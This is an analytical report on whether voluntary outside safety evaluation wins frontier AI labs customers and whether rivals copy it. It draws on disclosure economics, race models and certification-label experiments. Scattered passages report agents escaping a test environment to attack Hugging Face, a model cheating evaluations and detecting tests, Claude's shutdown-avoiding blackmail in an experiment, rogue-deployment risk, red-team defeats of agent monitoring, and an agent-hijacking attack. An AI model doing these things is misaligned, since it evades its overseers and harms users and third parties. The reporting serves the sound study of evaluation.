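# Voluntary safety pledges among frontier AI labs: whether outside evaluation wins customers and whether rivals follow

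## The labs, their customers and the kinds of outside evaluation

A voluntary safety pledge is a public promise about safety that no law requires and that the company can later change. Frontier AI labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have made several. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, made an unusually demanding one when it promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access close to that of its own staff. Would that promise bring Anthropic customers, and would its competitors make the same one?

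Anthropic's leaders have long hoped that outside evaluation would win customers and that rivals would follow. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company set out to prove that a careful lab can do well in business and to get AI companies competing over safety, which he calls a race to the top. Such a race needs buyers who can tell a careful lab from a careless one, so it depends heavily on what buyers can find out and what an outside evaluator could add.

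### Three kinds of buyer

The main American competitors are OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic, Google DeepMind (Gemini), Meta and xAI (Grok). Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba (Qwen) publish models that anyone can download and run. Consumers, businesses and governments buy these companies' products or use the free versions, and these groups differ in how much they can learn about a model's safety.

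Consumers have the least information about how safe a model is. At least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), and nearly all of them have only their own conversations and the news to go on. Labs often publish a system card, a report that includes some evaluation results, alongside a new model. It can give few details of how the lab got those results, as reporters found for NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. When DeepSeek released its v3.2 model in December 2025, the system card did not mention any safety tests before release. The company may have run tests without disclosing them, but outsiders had no way to know, as Shakeel Hashim pointed out in Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*.

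Businesses can do more for themselves by trying a model on their own documents and tasks, and by looking up comparisons, before they sign a contract. Vals AI, a for-profit startup, builds benchmarks that measure how models perform on industry-specific work. CNBC (2026) reported that Vals AI had grown from eight employees to roughly 30 within the year and had announced a $40 million funding round. Benchmarks like these mostly show whether a model does the job well. They give little warning that a model might work well for months and then do something nobody asked for with its access to the company's email.

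Governments are unusual customers because they also test models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) both have voluntary agreements with labs. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), a CAISI team got early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf, which helped the team understand how the system was built. After release, the team found two security flaws in it. By combining them with a technique for hijacking the agent, the team built an attack that worked about half the time and could have let an outsider control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. An ordinary customer could not have commissioned this work, and a procurement officer in another department benefits from it only if the testers share what they found.

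Customers have a selfish reason to want those flaws found, because the flaws would have hurt them. Much of outside evaluation looks for dangers that would mostly harm people who never bought anything, such as a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon, or a company on its way to losing control of its own AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision). A bank choosing between two models may well care about these dangers, but the cheaper lab's model will process its loan applications just as well.

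### Forms of outside evaluation, from the shallowest to the deepest

**Tests of a released model** need nobody's permission. The outsider sees what any customer sees, which is the model's answers or, if the developer has published the trained parameters, the model itself. The research nonprofit METR labels each evaluation on its *Featured Research* page either "Partnership" or "No company involvement". Three are labeled "No company involvement", all of Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen. The company loses no time and gives away no secrets, but it risks an embarrassing result that it had no chance to prepare for, about a product already on sale.

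**Tests before release** give evaluators a model that the public can't yet use. Each extra day of testing can be a day without sales, so evaluators get short windows. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models know about biology, five business days with its Astra model before release. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work, then received only four business days. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, attributed the haste to the companies having all the bargaining power.

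Testing a model at the point of release also misses any danger it poses earlier. Labs use their newest models internally, sometimes well before they sell them, and METR staff argued as early as January 2025 that a model can be dangerous during that period. In July 2026, for example, a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped their isolated environment during an evaluation and spent several days attacking Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models for other developers.

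**Investigation of an incident** starts after something has gone wrong. The outsider sees the records of one event: what the agents did, in what order, and what they wrote to each other. OpenAI brought in two METR staff members and a third researcher. They had two days on site at first and six in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). There was so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote afterwards that these agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. By this stage the company has already suffered most of the embarrassment. The danger is that investigators find the cause to be worse than the company had said, or find other incidents like it.

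**Embedded evaluation** places outside evaluators inside the company for a period. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes evaluators who observe models during training, follow decisions about building and releasing them, and talk directly to employees. They can check whether the company is keeping its commitments and report incidents. Amodei compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place among a bank's staff.

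Labs had already given outside evaluators some access. For its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with unpublished information about how the companies used them. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), it concluded that agents at these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge. A METR staff member also spent three weeks trying to defeat Anthropic's system for monitoring its own agents, and in the autumn a METR employee and a colleague from the nonprofit Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI. Both attempts revealed new vulnerabilities, according to METR's *Updates*.

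Access this deep means a lab's secrets could also leak from an evaluator's laptop. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing power or training, is commercially sensitive. The evaluator METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models in 2026 and had later probed its public infrastructure, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. A lab that fears leaks will want a say in what evaluators publish, and that can easily become editorial control, the power to decide what a report includes. Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026) reports that the principles OpenAI published for its assessors in September 2026 include time to fix findings before publication.

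**An audit of company practices** compares what the company promised with what it did, using policies, internal records and the company's own risk assessments as well as evidence from the model. METR's published reviews of sections of Anthropic's Risk Reports partly do this, since they check the company's reasoning about danger as well as its test scores. An embedded evaluator can also carry out an audit, and is better placed to do so than someone who is only sent documents. The company risks a written finding that it broke its own rules, which matters more to a lab in court. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and that the state's attorney general alleged 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

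### Who the evaluators are and who pays them

Andrew Freedman, who runs the policy nonprofit Fathom, told NPR that the field of outside evaluation consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. The labs they examine employ thousands of people and have raised tens of billions of dollars.

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is the best-known outside evaluator. Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, started it in 2022 as a project within another nonprofit. It had 20 employees in March 2024, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*, and still had fewer than 50 full-time staff in October 2026. Its funding has grown much faster. CNBC reported that METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024. The comparison is only a rough guide to growth,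 because the first figure counts pledges and the second counts a full year's contributions. Barnes has said that METR struggles to hire enough researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*.

Donors fund nearly all of METR's work, and it has a small contract with the European Union's AI Office. It refuses money from AI companies and donations from frontier lab employees, but it accepts free use of the companies' models, which is valuable because it uses them heavily. METR has acknowledged that this free use and its work with unreleased models give it an incentive to stay on good terms with the labs. It also works from a research centre that hosts some lab staff, and some of its people have close personal relationships with lab employees. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* noted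 that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Some of these ties are hard to avoid because most people who know how to test frontier models learned to do so at, or alongside, the companies that build them.

Several smaller groups have narrower specialities:

- Apollo Research studies whether a model might covertly work against its developers.
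- Transluce, a nonprofit, is examining the tests that OpenAI runs on its own models, to find what they miss.
- Goodfire analyses what happens inside a model while it trains. Its main audience at OpenAI will be OpenAI's own researchers, which makes it partly a supplier of debugging.
- Redwood Research is a nonprofit concerned with humans losing control of AI systems.

CAISI and AISI are publicly funded. AISI also helps fund METR, so the evaluators are not entirely separate.

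Accenture is a large consulting firm whose specialist AI business, Faculty, leads its work inside Anthropic. Anthropic pays for that work directly. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in this kind of evaluation, far more than the nonprofits can spend. Anthropic conceded that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation, and said that the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. On the day the two companies announced the partnership, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter arguing that evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the labs they assess. Accenture would have trouble meeting that condition because it also has a separate arrangement to promote Anthropic's tools to businesses.

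Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, recall that the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its books, and ignored signs of fraud. A small evaluator with one large client could face the same temptation, even if no one asked it to be lenient.

### What a passed test can tell a buyer

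Even when an evaluator is competent, independent and has enough time, a good result may predict little about how the model will behave in use. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to make results meaningful outside the specific test settings. Labs are also increasingly selling the kinds of system that are hardest to test. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said that the difficulty grows as evaluators move from a single model to a whole system and then to many agents working together, since each step adds new sources of variation.

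Bengio and colleagues found that models increasingly distinguish test settings from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. METR found that an unreleased OpenAI model repeatedly cheated on hard evaluations by accessing hidden information. A model that behaves well only because it is being tested can pass an evaluation and then behave differently for customers.

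Failed tests can mislead as well. In 2025 researchers at AISI criticised many evaluations of "scheming", in which a model secretly pursues its own ends, for relying on anecdotes and lacking control conditions. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes an Anthropic experiment in which Claude threatened to expose a fictional user's affair to avoid being shut down. The story was reported worldwide, but much of the coverage left out that the researchers had set out to produce blackmail and had closed off the model's other options. A customer who switched to a rival because of the headlines would have punished Anthropic for running and publishing the test, and the rivals' models that Anthropic tested had also tried to avoid the shutdown.

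Evaluation is still useful. Mallen thinks there is now fairly strong evidence that current models don't game their tasks in pursuit of some long-term goal, which he called "really good news". Conrad Stosz of Transluce counts evaluation results among the best evidence the industry has about safety. But a lab can say that outsiders evaluated its model whether they spent four days on biology questions or had months of access to its training runs, and a buyer who sees only the claim will have trouble telling which it was.

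## When a safety pledge wins customers and when rivals copy it

If used-car buyers can't tell well-kept cars from neglected ones, both sell at the same price, and an owner who paid for regular servicing gets nothing back for it. Economists call this the lemons problem. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), written by Askell, Brundage and Hadfield when all three worked at OpenAI, argues that AI buyers face it too. Businesses can't inspect a complex AI model much better than passengers can inspect the software that flies their plane. Buyers who can't tell four days of testing from several months of it, or judge how risky a model is, won't pay more for a safer one.

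### Promises that a careless lab would avoid

Saying that safety comes first is easy, so a careless lab will say it too. A promise is informative only if a careless lab would find it harder to keep than a careful one would. Economists call such a promise a signal, and warranties are the usual example. In a model that Michael Spence published in 1977, firms with good products offer larger warranties than firms with bad ones. A maker of reliable washing machines can afford a large warranty because few customers will claim on it.

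Hosting an outside evaluator takes staff time and sometimes a fee, and a careless lab spends as much on these as a careful one. But a lab that ran its tests and kept its records has little to fear from the evaluator, while a lab that skipped tests risks bad publicity and perhaps exposing evidence for a lawsuit. This risk does much more to make a pledge convincing than the amount spent. A careless lab could spend as much as Anthropic plans to spend on embedded evaluation, provided it had the right to approve the report. That right removes most of the risk, so buyers who know that a lab has it should discount the pledge heavily.

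Buyers also have to know how to interpret a signal. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, pointed out that the buyers in Spence's model must already know how closely warranties correlate with quality. Nobody knows how closely outside evaluation correlates with safety at frontier labs, because there are only a handful of these labs and none has hosted evaluators for long enough to show whether its models caused less trouble as a result.

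### Why silence should count against a seller

Grossman's own argument applies even to a seller with no track record. He imagined a single seller of apples in closed boxes. Buyers can see that a box might hold up to 100 apples, and they know that the seller has counted them. The seller may keep quiet, but he can't lie, because anyone can open the box afterwards and count again. If he says that it holds at least six apples, buyers should conclude that it holds exactly six, because if it held seven he would have said so and charged more. If he says nothing, they should assume that the box is empty, so he might as well give the true number.

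Milgrom (1981) reached the same conclusion in *Good News and Bad News*, and economists now call the process "unraveling". *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, a research review by Dranove and Jin (2010), explains that with several sellers the process starts with the best. That seller publishes its quality to distinguish itself from the rest. Buyers then know that every seller that hasn't published is worse, so the second-best publishes too, and so on until only the worst is left, with nothing to gain from publishing.

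Nobody would need to campaign for outside evaluation if the AI market worked like this. The safest lab would invite evaluators in, the others would follow one by one, and buyers would rightly treat the last lab to refuse as the most dangerous.

### Why sellers get away with saying nothing

In practice, sellers often withhold information about quality without losing customers for it. Before American law required nutrition labels, many makers of high-fat salad dressing left the fat content off the bottle. Mathios, whose study Dranove and Jin describe, found that the fattiest of these dressings lost significant sales once the makers had to print it. Shoppers evidently hadn't taken a missing figure as a sign of high fat. Jin found that only about half of American health maintenance organisations, a type of health insurer, published quality scores through a national accreditation body. Some of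 the others had submitted their data but told the body not to publish results under their name.

The unraveling argument depends on several assumptions, most of which fail in the AI market. One is that disclosure costs nothing. Jovanovic showed that when it does cost something, only sellers above a certain quality disclose, so buyers can't tell whether a silent seller is terrible or average. Embedded evaluation costs far more than printing a number on a box, so a fairly careful lab could reasonably decline it.

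Another assumption is that the seller knows the quality of its product, but a lab may not know how safe its system is. Askell and colleagues expected safety to be extremely difficult to measure, even for people who understand a system's technical details. If some sellers don't know their own quality, a seller with bad results can pass for one that never ran the test. Outsiders couldn't tell which was the case for DeepSeek's v3.2. Requiring labs to publish every result could make the problem worse by giving them a reason to find out less. Dranove and Jin give the example of a drug company that runs fewer studies of side effects.

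Even thorough testing may give a lab misleading results. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) argues that disclosure solves the problem of ordinary secrecy, such as trade secrets that protect sentencing software used by judges, but works far less well if a model can recognise an evaluation and adjust its behaviour.

Buyers have to notice which labs publish nothing and be able to compare what the others publish. Comparison is hard because the tests measure different things, such as a four-day biology test and a three-week attempt to defeat a monitoring system. A label that nobody compares with others can attract untrustworthy sellers. Edelman found that websites certified by TRUSTe, an online trust authority, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as websites without its certificate, and he blamed TRUSTe for certifying sites without much checking. Even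 when certifiers are honest, a company can commission several ratings and publish only the best, which gives buyers a flattering picture.

Competition between a few large sellers can weaken the argument further. Board showed that two rivals may both stay silent even when disclosure is free, because publishing can intensify price competition enough to outweigh the benefits to them. Disclosure can also hurt a whole industry. No cigarette maker wanted to publicise the long-term harm of smoking, even if its own brand was slightly less harmful, because smokers might have quit altogether. A lab that publishes alarming results about its model runs a similar risk, especially if its rivals' models would have behaved the same way.

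Grossman suggested a guarantee against breakdown for quality that is too costly to describe or to check even after the sale, such as how well a car is built. Such a guarantee could work for some AI failures. For example, a lab could compensate a customer whose files its agent deleted. But it offers little protection against a catastrophe. The damage could exceed what a company or its insurer could pay, as Askell and colleagues note, and most of the victims would not be customers.

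### What disclosure does to buyers when it happens

Studies of other markets suggest that buyers respond to published information about quality, though often weakly. Jin and Sorensen estimate that when the US government published ratings of health plans, only 0.7 percent of retired federal employees changed plan because of them. The information was worth about $160 a year to each person who switched, or $1.11 averaged over everyone. Employees of General Motors responded to overall ratings of their health plans but ignored the detailed scores, which suggests that buyers may not read a detailed evaluation report.

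Dranove and Sfekas found that New York's report cards on heart surgery didn't bring noticeably more patients to highly ranked hospitals. But hospitals whose rank differed from what people already believed did see their share of patients change. So a lab that buyers already consider careful may gain little from a good safety evaluation, while a lab with a poor reputation could gain a lot.

Safety can improve even if few customers switch to safer businesses. In the year after Los Angeles County made restaurants post hygiene grades in 1998, hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20 percent. Jin and Leslie attribute most of this to cleaner kitchens, in restaurants and at home, and little of it to diners choosing cleaner restaurants. But the county required those grades. An owner deciding whether to post one voluntarily would have had to consider how many diners it would attract.

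### Two labs and one pledge

A small example with invented numbers shows what a lab gains by volunteering and what its rival should do next. Lab A and Lab B each earn 50 a year, in any unit. Outside evaluation costs 4 a year, and buyers worth 10 a year will move to a lab that has it if the other doesn't.

If only Lab A pledges, it earns 50 + 10 − 4 = 56 and Lab B earns 40. Lab B can win its buyers back by spending 4 to copy the pledge, which would raise its earnings to 46, so it copies. Lab A then loses the buyers it gained but still pays for evaluation, and it also earns 46.

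Lab A is better off pledging alone if the buyers who would move are worth more than evaluation costs. Lab B is better off copying under the same condition, because the buyers A gains are the buyers B loses. So when the labs are equal, any pledge that benefits A gives B a reason to copy it. Anthropic's leaders hoped both to win customers and to have rivals follow, but in this example the lab that pledges first loses its new customers once its rival follows. The public gets two evaluated labs, and each lab is 4 poorer than when it started.

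A lab that expects its rival to copy its pledge may decide not to pledge first. Suppose Lab A is planning five years ahead. It gains 6 a year while it is alone and loses 4 a year once Lab B has copied it, so it gains overall only if B takes more than two years to do so. If A expects B to pledge anyway, A should pledge as well, since 46 is better than 40. The decision therefore depends largely on how quickly each lab thinks the other could pledge.

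If the buyers who care about evaluation are instead worth only 3, a lab that pledges alone earns 49, less than the 50 it earned before. So neither lab pledges, no matter how much the public would benefit.

Lab B might also find a cheaper way to copy, by making a weaker pledge that costs 1, perhaps a short test of a finished model. If buyers can't tell the two pledges apart, they go back to B, which earns 49, while A earns 46 with its stronger pledge. Lab A would do better to switch to the weak pledge too. Both labs would then earn 49 and claim outside evaluation, though neither would have had much of it.

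Evaluation might also bring in buyers who had stayed away from AI, such as hospitals or ministries. If it enlarges the market by 10 and the labs share the growth equally, each earns 50 + 5 − 4 = 51. Both are better off than before anyone pledged, so Lab A has no reason to regret being copied. This requires growth worth more than 8, the cost of evaluating both labs. But if evaluating one company reassures buyers about all of them, the others can collect their share of the growth without paying for evaluation, a problem the chemical industry ran into.

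| Case | Lab A | Lab B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither lab pledges | 50 | 50 |
| Only A pledges | 56 | 40 |
| Both pledge | 46 | 46 |
| Only A pledges, and buyers worth just 3 move | 49 | 47 |
| A pledges, and B makes a weaker pledge that looks the same | 46 | 49 |
| Both pledge, and the market grows by 10 | 51 | 51 |

### What would make an advantage last

Lab A keeps its lead if copying costs Lab B more than the lost buyers are worth. Suppose evaluation would cost B 12, because it has skipped tests that an evaluator would ask about or has secrets it can't risk leaking. Copying would leave B with 38, less than the 40 it earns without a pledge, so B doesn't copy and A goes on earning 56. The pledge now works as a signal, because only a lab with low enough evaluation costs gains by making it.

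Buyers who find it hard to switch back also protect the leader. A business that has rebuilt its software around one company's model may not want to do it again a year later. If buyers worth 7 of the original 10 stay with Lab A, Lab B would spend 4 to recover 3, so it won't copy the pledge. If buyers worth only 4 stay, B copies it, and A ends up back at 50, having gained only its early profits. The same reluctance to switch makes it harder for A to attract these buyers initially, as the health plan ratings suggest.

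A deeper evaluation would keep its commercial value for longer if buyers could see that it was deeper. For that, someone has to grade evaluations against a common standard that includes how long they lasted and who controlled the report. Without such grading, rivals can win customers with a cheaper, shallower evaluation.

Finally, a lab needs enough capacity to serve the customers it attracts. Dranove and Jin note that good schools and hospitals with no spare places gain nothing from publishing their quality. A lab short of computing power would be in the same position, and might rather spend its money on chips.

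### Races in which cutting safety pays

Evaluation can delay a release as well as cost money. Suppose it delays Lab A's next model by a few weeks, and buyers worth 8 leave for Lab B's newer one. A's pledge still attracts buyers worth 10, so A ends up with 50 + 10 − 8 − 4 = 48 and would have done better not to pledge. Lab B also earns 48, and copying the pledge would reduce that to 46. Neither lab pledges, even though buyers care about safety as much as before, because they care almost as much about having the latest model.

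*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the extreme case, a race with no customers. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between zero and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works. If it doesn't, there is a disaster and every team gets 0. If it does, the winner gets 1 and each other team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, or how much a team minds losing.

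When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, a team that reduces its safety slightly has a slightly better chance of winning. It also makes its own victory slightly more dangerous, but that matters only if it would have won anyway, which is less likely the more teams there are. The two effects balance when each team sets its safety at the maximum capability divided by *e* × *n*, where *n* is the number of teams. If that value is more than 1, each team chooses full safety.

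In the model, when maximum capability is 1 and enmity is complete (*e* = 1), two teams each choose a safety level of one half, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams, it is 80 percent. If two teams mind losing only half as much, they choose full safety and the chance of disaster falls to zero.

If the teams can see each other's capabilities, the danger for the two hostile teams rises from 50 percent to about 67 percent, because a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay in front. Outside evaluation could add to this danger, since a report on an unreleased model can show competitors how far ahead the lab is. Evaluators could avoid some of this by publishing what they learn about safeguards but not capabilities. But Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy makes trust between teams harder to build, and trust lowers enmity.

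Askell and colleagues asked why drug companies, which also profit from being early, don't race to the bottom in the same way. They answered that regulators, courts and customers make unsafe drugs expensive for the companies that sell them. They argued that these pressures were weaker for AI, so the labs would need to cooperate. They conceded that being first may bring no lasting advantage, in which case labs have less reason to hurry.

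In their analysis, cooperating means developing AI responsibly. It is rational for a lab if it has a higher expected payoff than not cooperating, given how likely the lab thinks the other is to cooperate. In the first version of the two-lab example, that likelihood makes no difference, because pledging earns Lab A 6 more than not pledging whatever Lab B does.

When the reward depends on both labs pledging, each needs to be confident that the other will. Suppose that no buyers switch between them, but that the market grows by 10 if both accept evaluators, because some governments will buy only when the whole industry looks safe. A lab earns 51 if both pledge, 46 if it pledges alone and 50 if it does nothing. It should pledge only if it is more than 80 percent sure that its rival will too. A conditional pledge lowers this threshold. If a lab can withdraw after spending 1 instead of 4 when its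 rival doesn't pledge, it needs to be only 50 percent sure. But a promise that a lab can drop so cheaply is less reassuring to buyers.

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) tests conditional promises in a simulated race. Unsafe developers move faster than safe ones and pay nothing for precautions, but they may lose everything in a disaster. Over time, developers copy the strategies that earn the most. Two developers can agree to act safely, and the simulation slows down anyone who signs the agreement and then breaks it, but does not penalize a developer who never signs.

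This worked well when everyone would earn more by being safe but each was tempted to cheat. The successful strategy was to sign, keep the agreement, punish partners who broke it, and race without precautions against anyone who refused to sign. A unilateral pledge is a different strategy, because it requires a lab to keep its promise whatever its rivals do. When the penalty hurt the punisher as much as the cheat, some developers began to sign and then cheat.

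The model has two limits that matter for frontier labs. It assumes that everyone can see when a developer breaks an agreement, but at an AI lab someone on the inside would usually have to find out. Embedded evaluators could do that. The model also counts only the developers' own gains and losses. When unsafe developers work one and a half times as fast, the model rates skipping precautions as better for the developers as a group up to a one-in-three chance of disaster, without counting the harm to other people who would live through it.

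More recent papers disagree about how much a shared danger would restrain labs or countries. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) considers a race in which the winner gets a large advantage, and concludes that players deploy early however large the possible catastrophe is. A disaster that strikes everyone would harm a cautious lab as much as a reckless one, so fear of it gives neither much reason to hold back alone. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful and think countries' self-interest could lead to a moratorium on superintelligence. Governments can pass laws that bind every lab on their territory, which no single company can do.

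Neither Armstrong's race nor Han's simulation includes customers who prefer the safer product. Enough of them could turn a race to the bottom into the contest over safety that Anthropic hoped for, provided that the lab doesn't lose more buyers through the delay from evaluation than evaluation brings in.

### What the history of pledges can test

Competitors should copy a pledge fairly soon if it wins many customers, so if they ignore it for years, the most likely explanation is that it won few. Anyone who claims that a pledge succeeded commercially but rivals still wouldn't match it needs to explain why, for example by showing that the rivals had more to hide or that customers couldn't easily switch back.

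Where buyers can't compare pledges, a rival's copy will probably be less demanding than the original. Rivals will probably announce something with a similar name quickly but take longer to accept the most demanding terms, such as giving evaluators long access to unreleased models or the freedom to publish. An announcement alone is therefore weak evidence that a rival has matched the original pledge.

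Large businesses and governments should respond more to a safety pledge than consumers do, because they can find out more about it. If a lab's sales grow just as fast among people who have never heard of its evaluators, a better model or a lower price is a more plausible cause than the pledge.

A pledge that no rival has matched should be hardest to keep when competitors are close behind and evaluation delays releases. A lab driven only by profit would loosen its pledge under those conditions. Askell and colleagues assume such a lab as a worst case, but they don't think real companies are like that. A lab that kept an unmatched pledge to its own clear disadvantage would be evidence for their view.

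Rivals might also match a pledge that attracted hardly any customers. In the two-lab example that would be a mistake, because Lab B would be spending 4 to keep buyers worth 3. If real labs do this, they probably have another reason, such as the threat of regulation, pressure from their own staff or a recent scandal.

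## Experiments and polls on whether people prefer independently checked AI

In the two-lab example, making a pledge helped a lab only if enough buyers would move to it as a result. Researchers have tried to measure this kind of preference by showing people an AI product with or without a certification label. Like the mark on organic food, the label means that someone has checked the product against a standard. Pollsters have also asked Americans what they want from AI companies and which ones they trust.

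### How a label affects the product that carries it

The most direct evidence comes from three experiments in *Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026). In the first, 128 people imagined applying for a job at a company that used an AI system called MyJob to decide whom to interview. Half of them also saw a label certifying MyJob as trustworthy AI, with an explanation of what that meant. Everyone then rated on seven-point scales how competent and well-meaning they thought MyJob was, and how strongly they intended to use systems like it.

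People who saw the label rated MyJob's competence 0.95 points higher, its goodwill 0.84 points higher and their own intention to use it 1.10 points higher. The label seems to have worked by raising trust, since it had no significant effect on intention after controlling for trust. Participants were recruited through social media and direct messages. Two-thirds lived in Germany and the average age was 28, so they don't represent AI customers as a whole.

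The second experiment had 232 participants, recruited in the same way, and added a more detailed label listing seven requirements for trustworthy AI drawn up by a European Commission expert group. Participants trusted the system more with the detailed label than with the simple one. The detailed label raised intention to use MyJob by 2.46 points, compared with 2.21 for the simple label. In the first experiment, which used the same imaginary system and the same kind of participant, the simple label had raised intention to use by only half as much. Because the effect doubled between two nearly identical experiments, neither result for the simple label is much use for forecasting what a label would do in a real market.

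The third experiment is the best of the three because it drew on a larger and more varied group. The researchers recruited 846 people through the survey platform Prolific to match the UK population by gender, age and ethnicity. The detailed label raised their average intention to use the system from 3.40 to 4.04. This 0.64-point increase was only about a quarter of the label's effect in the second experiment. Since 4 is the middle of the scale, the average participant was still about neutral on using a system that experts had certified.

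### How a label affects the product without one

The third experiment also tested how people respond to an unlabeled product after seeing a labeled one. This is the closest experimental evidence on how a pledge might affect a rival lab that hasn't made it.

Each participant rated two systems. Some rated MyJob and MyUni, which make important decisions; MyUni assesses university applications. Others rated MyMusic and MySeries, which recommend songs and television series. Half of the participants saw the detailed label on one of their two systems, and the other half saw it on neither. All participants read that some AI systems had received a certification label, and they read beside each system without one that it had not.

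| Average rating, from 1 to 7 | People who saw a label | People who saw none | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **System with a label for half the participants** | | | |
| Trust in its competence | 5.06 | 4.27 | +0.79 |
| Trust in its goodwill | 4.69 | 3.75 | +0.94 |
| Intention to use it | 4.04 | 3.40 | +0.64 |
| **System without a label for anyone** | | | |
| Trust in its competence | 3.92 | 4.21 | −0.29 |
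| Trust in its goodwill | 3.53 | 3.66 | −0.13 |
| Intention to use it | 3.03 | 3.32 | −0.29 |

People who saw a label on one system trusted the other system's competence less and were less inclined to use it, by 0.29 points in each case. Both drops are statistically significant but small, between a fifth and a quarter of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers vary). Trust in the other system's goodwill fell by even less, and that drop could be due to chance.

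Labeling one of the two systems widened the gap between people's intentions to use them from 0.08 points to 1.01. Of the extra 0.93 points, 0.64 came from stronger intentions to use the labeled system and 0.29, nearly a third, came from weaker intentions to use the other.

In the simplest version of the two-lab example, every buyer that Lab A gained was one that Lab B lost. The experiment looks more like a mixture of that case and the one in which evaluation enlarges the market, because the system with the label gained about twice as much as the other lost. But participants could say that they would use both systems or neither, which a business signing a single contract can't do. The two systems also weren't competitors, since one screened job applicants and the other screened students. If only one of two rival chatbots had a label, the other might lose more, but the experiment can't show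 this.

The label made people doubt that the system without it worked well. de Almeida and colleagues attribute the drop in people's intention to use that system mainly to this loss of trust in its competence. A lab that turns evaluators away might therefore lose some of its reputation for quality, even among buyers who never think about catastrophes. In their results, they report a significant drop in intention to use the unlabeled system, but in their discussion they write that intention didn't fall directly. The two statements are compatible because the drop was no longer significant once the researchers controlled for trust.

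The sentence pointing out that a system had no label probably made people notice this more than they would in a real market, where labs don't advertise that no outsider has examined their model. Participants who saw no label at all read the same sentence, so it can't by itself explain the difference between the two groups. But it made everyone aware that a missing label was worth noticing, which shoppers don't always realize on their own.

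The researchers randomised the order of the systems, so half the participants saw MyUni or MySeries first, but the paper doesn't make clear whether the label then moved to that system. If it stayed on MyJob and MyMusic, half of the people in the label group rated the other system before they had seen any label. Their answers would dilute the average, so the true effect on people who had seen a label would be larger than the measured one. The researchers found that order made no significant difference, which suggests that the label did move. They also didn't check whether participants noticed or understood the label.

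People's assumptions about a product with no label may depend on whether they know that labels exist. Pfeuffer (2025), in *Instilling (Dis-)Trust in AI Products*, asked 102 people about an imaginary smart fridge and an imaginary voice assistant. They rated the products first with no information about privacy or data security, then with labels that graded the products low, intermediate or high on both. Trust rose with the grade, and people trusted the unlabeled products about as much as those with the intermediate grade, so a company with a low grade would have been trusted more if it had not shown the label.

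In Grossman's argument, buyers prevent this by assuming the worst of a silent seller. Pfeuffer's participants had no reason to do so when they gave their first ratings, because they had not yet heard of the labels. Participants in the larger experiment did know about them, and those who saw a certified system rated the uncertified one 0.29 points lower on a seven-point scale. Grossman's argument predicts a drop, but this one is much smaller than it would be if participants had assumed the worst. The first lab to make a serious pledge might lead buyers to ask why the others haven't, without driving many of them away from those labs.

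Pfeuffer also asked how much more people would pay for the better of two grades, and people accepted larger price increases for higher grades. Labels in words earned more trust than graphical ones, but people would pay more for a better grade when a graphic showed it. So a label that wins more trust won't necessarily let a company charge more.

### When people want a label and who should award it

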